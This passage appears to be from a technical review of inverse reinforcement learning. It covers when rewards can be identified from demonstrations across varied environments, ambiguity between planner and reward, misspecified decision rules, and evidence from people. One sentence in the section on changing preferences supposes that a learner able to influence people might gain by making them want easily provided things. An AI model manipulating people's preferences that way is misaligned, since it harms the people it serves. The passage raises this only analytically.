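| Switch from 2 | −γ | 1 | −γp | 1 − γ + γp |

The rank falls short of four by the number of independent ways to combine the columns into zero. In any such combination, the two rows for staying make the weights on v′ the exact opposites of the weights on v. If w₁ and w₂ are the weights on v(1) and v(2), the rows for switching then require

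γ(1 − p)(w₁ − w₂) = 0.

If p is below 1, w₁ and w₂ must be equal. The only remaining combination corresponds to adding a constant to the reward, so the rank is 3 and the learner can determine the reward up to a constant. If p = 1, the environments are identical and w₁ and w₂ can take any values, so the rank is 2 and the two demonstrators remain indistinguishable.

Most pairs of environments pass this test. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random pairs with 18 states and 5 actions, and all of them had the required rank of 35. So did a pair of 100-square grids in which moves went astray with probability 0.4 in one and 0.2 in the other. Two discount factors in a single grid were also enough. Two discount factors suffice exactly when one environment would suffice for a learner who knows that the reward depends only on the state. In the two-state example, this knowledge would immediately rule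 out the payments for switching.

A deadline can take the place of a second environment. A demonstrator considers only the immediate reward on the last step and looks one step ahead on the step before that, so changes in its behaviour over time help separate present from future rewards. Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024) found in *Learning True Objectives* that a single 5 × 5 grid with a deadline of 15 steps determines the reward up to a constant. This no longer held when they removed the option to stay in the same square. If the squares of such a grid are coloured like a chessboard, every move goes from black to white or from white to black. Adding one amount to the reward of every black square and another to that of every white square therefore changes the total reward of every path from a given start by the same amount.

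### What further environments cannot add

Some ambiguity remains no matter how many environments the learner observes. Rolland and colleagues proved that this happens whenever the state includes a variable whose changes are unaffected by the demonstrator's actions or by the other variables. For example, a farmer who hates rain may plant the same crops as one who does not mind it. Observing both in different climates does not help, because neither can change the weather. The ambiguity matters only if someone uses the inferred reward in a setting where the variable can be controlled.

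A reward can transfer to a new environment even if it remains ambiguous. Rolland and colleagues showed that any reward consistent with two environments will produce optimal behaviour in a third exactly when a demonstration in the third would reveal nothing new about the reward. In a grid with random wind, demonstrators under four wind patterns were enough to guarantee transfer, although they did not determine the reward. Rolland and colleagues also tested a model of a firm that invests while its productivity fluctuates. With 400 states, determining the reward required a rank of 799, but the rank was only 552. Rewards from two mildly volatile environments were still certain to transfer to a much more volatile one. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, the learner could determine it exactly.

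Potential shaping is another ambiguity that new dynamics may not remove. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′ never changes optimal behaviour, for any function Φ. Along any path the additions cancel except for −Φ at the starting state, which the demonstrator cannot affect. If rewards depend only on the current state and action, the added term can only use the average of Φ(s′) under one environment's dynamics, and different dynamics give a different average. This is why a second environment helped in the two-state example, where the payment was for attempting to switch. If the demonstrator instead received 9 for arriving in state 2 and lost 9 for leaving it, it would behave under any dynamics like the one paid 1 per step. Confusing the two would not harm the learner as long as the discount stayed at 0.9.

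Some environments add nothing because earlier ones already supplied the same information, as in Larian and colleagues' example of two grids. Their experiments suggest that this is common. They generated 50 small grids with the same reward and different layouts, and held out 10 for testing. A teacher who knew the reward needed demonstrations from only 4.3 grids on average to convey every constraint the training grids could provide. The learner then made no errors in the held-out grids, which came from the same generator. In a second experiment, which used mazes with lava, demonstrations from 5.5 mazes were enough for nearly perfect results. When the environments were chosen at random, the same number of demonstrations covered slightly more of them (5.2 grids and 7.1 mazes) but conveyed only a small fraction of the constraints. Which environments the learner sees therefore matters more than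 how many, and a learner that cannot choose its environments cannot count on seeing the useful ones.

### When the difference is too small to use

The rank condition assumes that the learner knows the demonstrator's choice probabilities exactly. Suppose the faulty switch in the two-state example works 99% of the time. The rank is still 3, but in that environment the rewards for switching are equivalent to 1 per step in state 2, plus a bonus of 0.09 for switching from state 1 and a penalty of 0.09 for switching from state 2. The bonus and penalty have little net effect on the demonstrator's choices, because a demonstrator that stays in state 1 can still earn the bonus later, and one that takes the penalty in state 2 can then earn the bonus. With λ = 1, a demonstrator rewarded for switching makes the more likely choice about 71.3% of the time, compared with 71.1% for one rewarded 1 per step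 in state 2. The learner would need hundreds of thousands of observed choices to tell them apart reliably. A learner that picked the wrong reward would fail badly in environments where the switch seldom works.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the same thing can happen when the dynamics are visibly different. In their example, one of two states carries a reward of 1. In one environment, the demonstrator lands in the unrewarded state with probability 0.75 whatever it does. In the other, the probability is 0.25, except that one action in one state raises it by a small amount β. Any β above zero satisfies the rank condition, but the demonstrator has so little influence in either environment that its behaviour hardly depends on the reward. A learner could infer the opposite of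 the true reward, and the demonstrator would still look optimal in one environment and nearly optimal in the other. In a third environment, where actions do matter, optimising the inferred reward loses about 4.81, on a scale where collecting the true reward at every step is worth 10.

What counts is how much the ambiguities of the two environments overlap. Each environment confines the reward to a thin slab around a flat set of equivalent rewards. If the two flat sets cross at a wide angle, the slabs have only a small region in common. If they are nearly parallel, the common region is long, and its far end can be a long way from the truth. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure this with the second principal angle φ between the sets (the smallest angle is always zero, because both sets contain the constant rewards). If the demonstrators are within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, the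 loss in any new dynamics is at most

ε̂ / (C·sin²(φ/2)),

where C depends on the demonstrator's noise and the size of the problem. Halving a small angle roughly quadruples the bound.

The bound is very loose. If the largest reward equals the noise level λ and the discount is 0.9, one of its factors is e²⁰, or about 485 million. The bound also gets worse as the demonstrator becomes less noisy, since someone who almost never takes the second-best action reveals little about how close its value is to that of the best action. Still, the angle predicted the pattern in their experiments. They inferred a reward from two demonstrators on a windy grid, one with the wind blowing north and one with it blowing east, and tested it with a south wind and with no wind but rearranged actions. Stronger winds widened the angle between the two environments, and the learned reward then transferred better to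 both tests.

A reward learned in one environment works well in another with nearly the same dynamics, because every angle between the two is small. For the same reason, seeing both gives the learner little help with an environment unlike either.

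## What varied environments can show about human values

Amin and colleagues presented their 2017 method as a contribution to AI safety. They wanted to prevent reward misspecification, in which a system pursues a stated goal that leaves out something people care about. In their example, a self-driving car rewarded for parallel parking parks successfully but boxes in the cars around it. The unknown reward θ represents the person's safety concerns and general preferences, which the stated goal leaves out. People cannot write θ down, but they can show how they would drive and judge how the car drives. Amin and colleagues write that if the system knew θ, "the concerns addressed in this paper would be solved".

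A learner can recover θ from several environments only if it knows how the person turns a reward into actions and θ is the same in every environment. The learner and the person must also describe the world by the same states and agree on the dynamics, and the environments must differ enough to satisfy the rank and angle conditions. The need for a shared description is easy to overlook. If the reward is modeled as a weighted sum of known features and courtesy is not one of them, the learner cannot discover from any environment that the person values courtesy. The assumptions about how people decide and what they want are even harder to meet.

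### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) dropped the assumption that the learner knows the person's decision rule. It split behaviour into a reward R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy and contains all of the person's biases and mistakes. The learner sees only the resulting policy, p(R). For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. Behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward without an assumption about the planner.

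Some of these pairs are very simple. A person who maximises R acts exactly like one who minimises −R. A planner that ignores the reward and has the observed behaviour built in fits any reward, including zero. A short-sighted planner that always takes the action with the largest immediate reward fits if the reward is 1 for whatever the person did and 0 for everything else.

Armstrong and Mindermann state that observing the person in more environments cannot resolve this ambiguity, although their theorems concern a single environment. The extension is short. Let p(R, E) be the policy that the planner produces in environment E, and let −p be the planner that treats every reward as p treats its negative. Then

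(−p)(−R, E) = p(−(−R), E) = p(R, E)

for every E, so no environment can separate the two pairs. The planner with built-in behaviour also survives, provided it contains the person's policy for each environment. Variety does rule out the short-sighted planner if the person takes different actions in the same state in two environments, because a single reward cannot make each of them the only immediate best.

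In Amin and Singh's method, each new environment narrows both the set of rewards that a maximiser could have and the set that a minimiser could have. The second set is the first with the signs reversed, so the learner may end up with a very precise estimate that has the wrong sign.

Preferring simple explanations does not help identify the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing the sign of both adds almost nothing to that length. Another planner ignores the reward it is given and maximises R, which is written into the planner itself. Its program is barely longer than one that describes a maximiser and R separately, and unlike a planner with a separate entry for every environment, it does not grow as environments are added. A realistic account of a person is probably longer, because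 it has to specify every bias. For example, in one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

### Assumptions from outside the behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that nobody believes people try to minimise what they value. They point out that people constantly judge what others want and where they act irrationally, and that these judgements often agree. Human observers face the same ambiguity as machines, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a small set of them would let a learner infer the rest from enough data.

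However, it is not obvious whose assumptions to use. Cultures differ in how they explain the same behaviour, and people disagree about which choices between gambles are rational. Asking people about their own values does not settle this either, because the order of the questions can change their answers.

The known task reward in the 2017 method already introduces an assumption of this kind. Suppose we pay someone to enter a room, and they go in more often as the payment rises. If the payment counts as a reward, the person cannot be minimising their total reward, because a minimiser would go in less often. But this settles the sign of the intrinsic reward only if the person pursues the intrinsic reward in the same way as the payment. Someone may be good at earning money but undermine their own health despite valuing it. Their behaviour could look the same as that of someone who wants to be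 unhealthy and succeeds, and changing the payments would not distinguish the two.

The person's objections to the learner's mistakes may help more. Objections are also behaviour, so in principle the same doubt applies to them, but assuming that people object to what they dislike is safer than assuming that they plan optimally.

### When the assumed decision rule is slightly wrong

A learner with roughly the right decision rule can still infer the wrong reward. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in the rule are harmless when the learner sees a complete policy in one environment. If the learner assumes optimal behaviour, no error is harmless. If it instead assumes a softmax over the values of optimal play, it infers a reward with the right optimal policies from anyone who takes the best actions most often and every other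 action at least occasionally. But to rank all policies correctly, it can be wrong only about the amount of noise. The same limit applies to a learner that assumes the noisily optimal demonstrator of the later theory, whose values include a bonus for randomness.

Assuming the wrong noise level caused a loss for Villin and colleagues' learner only because it also acts with the assumed amount of noise. A learner that maximised the rescaled reward without noise would lose nothing.

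Errors in the discount or the dynamics are more serious. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 (the same ranking of policies) to 1 (the opposite ranking). They prove that even the smallest error in the discount can leave the inferred reward at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true one.

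For example, suppose a person with a discount of 0.9 is indifferent to joining a club, and the learner assumes a discount of 0.91. The learner could infer a reward of −9.1 for joining, 0.9 for each further step in the club and 10 for leaving. At a discount of 0.91 these rewards cancel, however long the person stays. At the true discount of 0.9, joining for good is worth −9.1 + 0.9 × 9 = −1. If the rewards were a hundred times larger, they would still cancel at 0.91, but joining for good would be worth −100 at the true discount, which could outweigh everything else the person cares about. New dynamics would not expose the error, because the rewards are a form of potential shaping.

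This worst case requires a reward that depends on both the current and next state. Amin and Singh attach rewards to states, which rules out the example, and Skalse and Abate note that their negative results may not hold when the possible rewards are restricted. A wrong discount can still cause harm when rewards are attached to states, as in the maze example with squares x and y.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, concluded that very mild errors in the decision rule can cause very large errors in the reward. One of their results concerns small disturbances of the observed policy. Two people with very weak, opposite preferences both act almost at random, so a tiny error in measuring their behaviour can reverse the inferred reward. The proof relies on rewards close to zero, which Skalse and Abate consider unlikely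 in practice.

Villin and colleagues have a more encouraging result for the case of several environments. They assume that a single reward close to the true one explains the demonstrator's behaviour in every available environment. The bound on the learner's loss then gains a term proportional to the demonstrator's largest shortfall, which more demonstrations do not remove. The result covers a person who is slightly and consistently mistaken about the goal, but not someone whose mistakes depend on the environment, such as a dieter who avoids the bakery when planning a route but buys a cake when walking past it.

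### What the demonstrator believes

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares the machine-learning work with its counterpart in economics. Researchers in both fields assume that people maximise expected reward given their beliefs about what their actions will do. The learning algorithm usually treats these beliefs as correct. If they are wrong, the effect of a belief can be misread as a preference. For example, someone who drinks a herbal tea only because they wrongly think it prevents colds may appear to enjoy the taste.

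Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a very strong hand, and Bob can beat it only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want to win the money and judge from the odds that Bob doesn't have those cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he does have them. Both explanations fit her call, even though the two rewards are exact opposites.

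A second situation could separate them. If Alice knew Bob's cards and saw that hers were better, she would call if she wanted the money and fold if she wanted him to win. This situation changes what she knows and can leave the dynamics the same. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that in practice observers could tell what Alice wanted by watching her in other circumstances, but add that they would already be making many normative assumptions. A false belief is harder to detect when a person holds it everywhere. The tea drinker, for example, will drink the tea in any environment where colds are a risk.

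Economists also interpret randomness differently. Under the noisily optimal rule, a less valuable action looks like a mistake. In the economic models that Rawat and Rust describe, people choose optimally, and their choices look random to an observer who doesn't know everything they know. Both interpretations can give the same formula for the choice probabilities, but a system that treats the rarer choices as mistakes would correct them even if the person had good reasons for making them.

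### Preferences that change with the setting

If preferences depend on the setting, intersecting the consistent sets can produce a reward that is wrong in every setting. Suppose a person values being on a quiet street at 0.3 on workdays and 0.7 at weekends, on the canonical scale from 0 to 1, and the learner does not know that the day matters. On a workday, the person gives up the quiet street for a gamble worth 0.55. At the weekend, they turn down a gamble worth 0.5 and stay. The learner concludes that the street's value lies between 0.5 and 0.55, a narrow range that excludes the true value on both days.

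If the workday gamble had been worth 0.4 and the weekend gamble 0.6, the same person's choices would have exposed the error, since no value is both at most 0.4 and at least 0.6. In this example, a contradiction appears only if both gambles are worth between 0.3 and 0.7 and the workday gamble is worth less. Even then, constant rewards remain in the consistent set, because they fit any behaviour. A learner left with only constant rewards should doubt its assumptions before it concludes that the person has no preferences.

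A noisily optimal demonstrator allows a stricter check. With 100 states and 5 actions, the choice probabilities in two environments give 800 independent numbers. The reward has 500 numbers, but adding the same constant to all of them does not affect behaviour, so only 499 matter. If the premises hold, at least 301 of the 800 numbers must follow from the others. A mismatch means that at least one premise is false, but does not show which. Some errors pass every check, such as reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward, or misjudging the noise by the same factor everywhere.

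The learner could deal with the quiet street by including the day in the state. The reward would then be stable again, but workday behaviour would no longer help the learner infer what the person wants at weekends. If every environment had its own states, watching ten environments together would be no better than watching each one alone.

People's behaviour can also change without their preferences changing. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, people buy a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement. They may want different things when the advertisement is present, or they may want the same things but the advertisement has overridden their judgement. A learner that assumes people are rational has to accept the first explanation. If it can also influence people, it may expect to gain by making them want things that are easy to provide.

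### Evidence from people

The maze experiments of Amin and Singh, Kleine Buening and colleagues, and Villin and colleagues used simulated demonstrators, so they could not test whether people meet the premises. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 study by Orsini and colleagues that found observable differences between human data and data generated by the standard decision rules. They also cite evidence that people discount hyperbolically, so a reward loses value quickly over short delays and more slowly over long ones. Such a person can plan to resist a temptation and then give in when it is close. A 2021 experimental study by Chan and colleagues found that assuming the wrong decision rule led to large errors in the inferred reward, and that more accurate rules reduced them.

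In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, Barnes and colleagues (2024) fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million real trips from Google Maps. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16% to 24%. Trips differ in their starting points, destinations and traffic, so the improvement is good evidence that rewards inferred from people in many settings can be useful. It is weaker evidence about values, because the model estimates one preference function for many travellers, whereas Amin and Singh's argument is about a single demonstrator, and because choosing a route involves few of the concerns that θ is supposed to represent.

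Economists sometimes have to infer preferences from data with very little policy variation. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has seldom changed. Gillingham and colleagues (2022), whose work Rawat and Rust describe, inferred car owners' preferences under this tax regime and simulated how they would respond to others. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher fuel tax could leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and cut emissions. Because the tax varied so little, these predictions depend heavily on the assumed model of how people choose.

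### Acting well without knowing the reward

The best argument for using several environments is that a learner only has to act well in the environments it will meet. Amin and colleagues argue that identifying the reward up to behavioural equivalence is enough for perfect generalisation to new tasks. Sometimes even less is enough, as in Rolland and colleagues' windy grid. Using several environments also exposes rewards that fit only one of them.

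If the remaining rewards call for different behaviour in a new environment, the learner needs a way to choose what to do. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, compare three ways. The learner can pick any reward that fits, which often generalises badly. It can guard against the worst case, which may be too cautious and is generally hard to compute. Or it can minimise its average shortfall over the remaining rewards. Because a policy's value is linear in the reward, this only requires finding the best policy for the average reward.

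The average depends on how much weight each reward gets, and Lazzati and Metelli show that equal weights within fixed limits can favour some behaviour before the learner has observed any. More environments leave fewer rewards to weigh. But they do not help a learner that gives equal weight to R and −R, because its average reward is zero and all policies score the same.

Even this ambiguity is harmless if the system only has to imitate the person. A maximiser of R and a minimiser of −R also behave identically in new environments, so a learner that keeps the planner and the reward together predicts the same behaviour with either pair. The sign matters once the system discards the planner and maximises the reward directly, which it must do to outperform the person.
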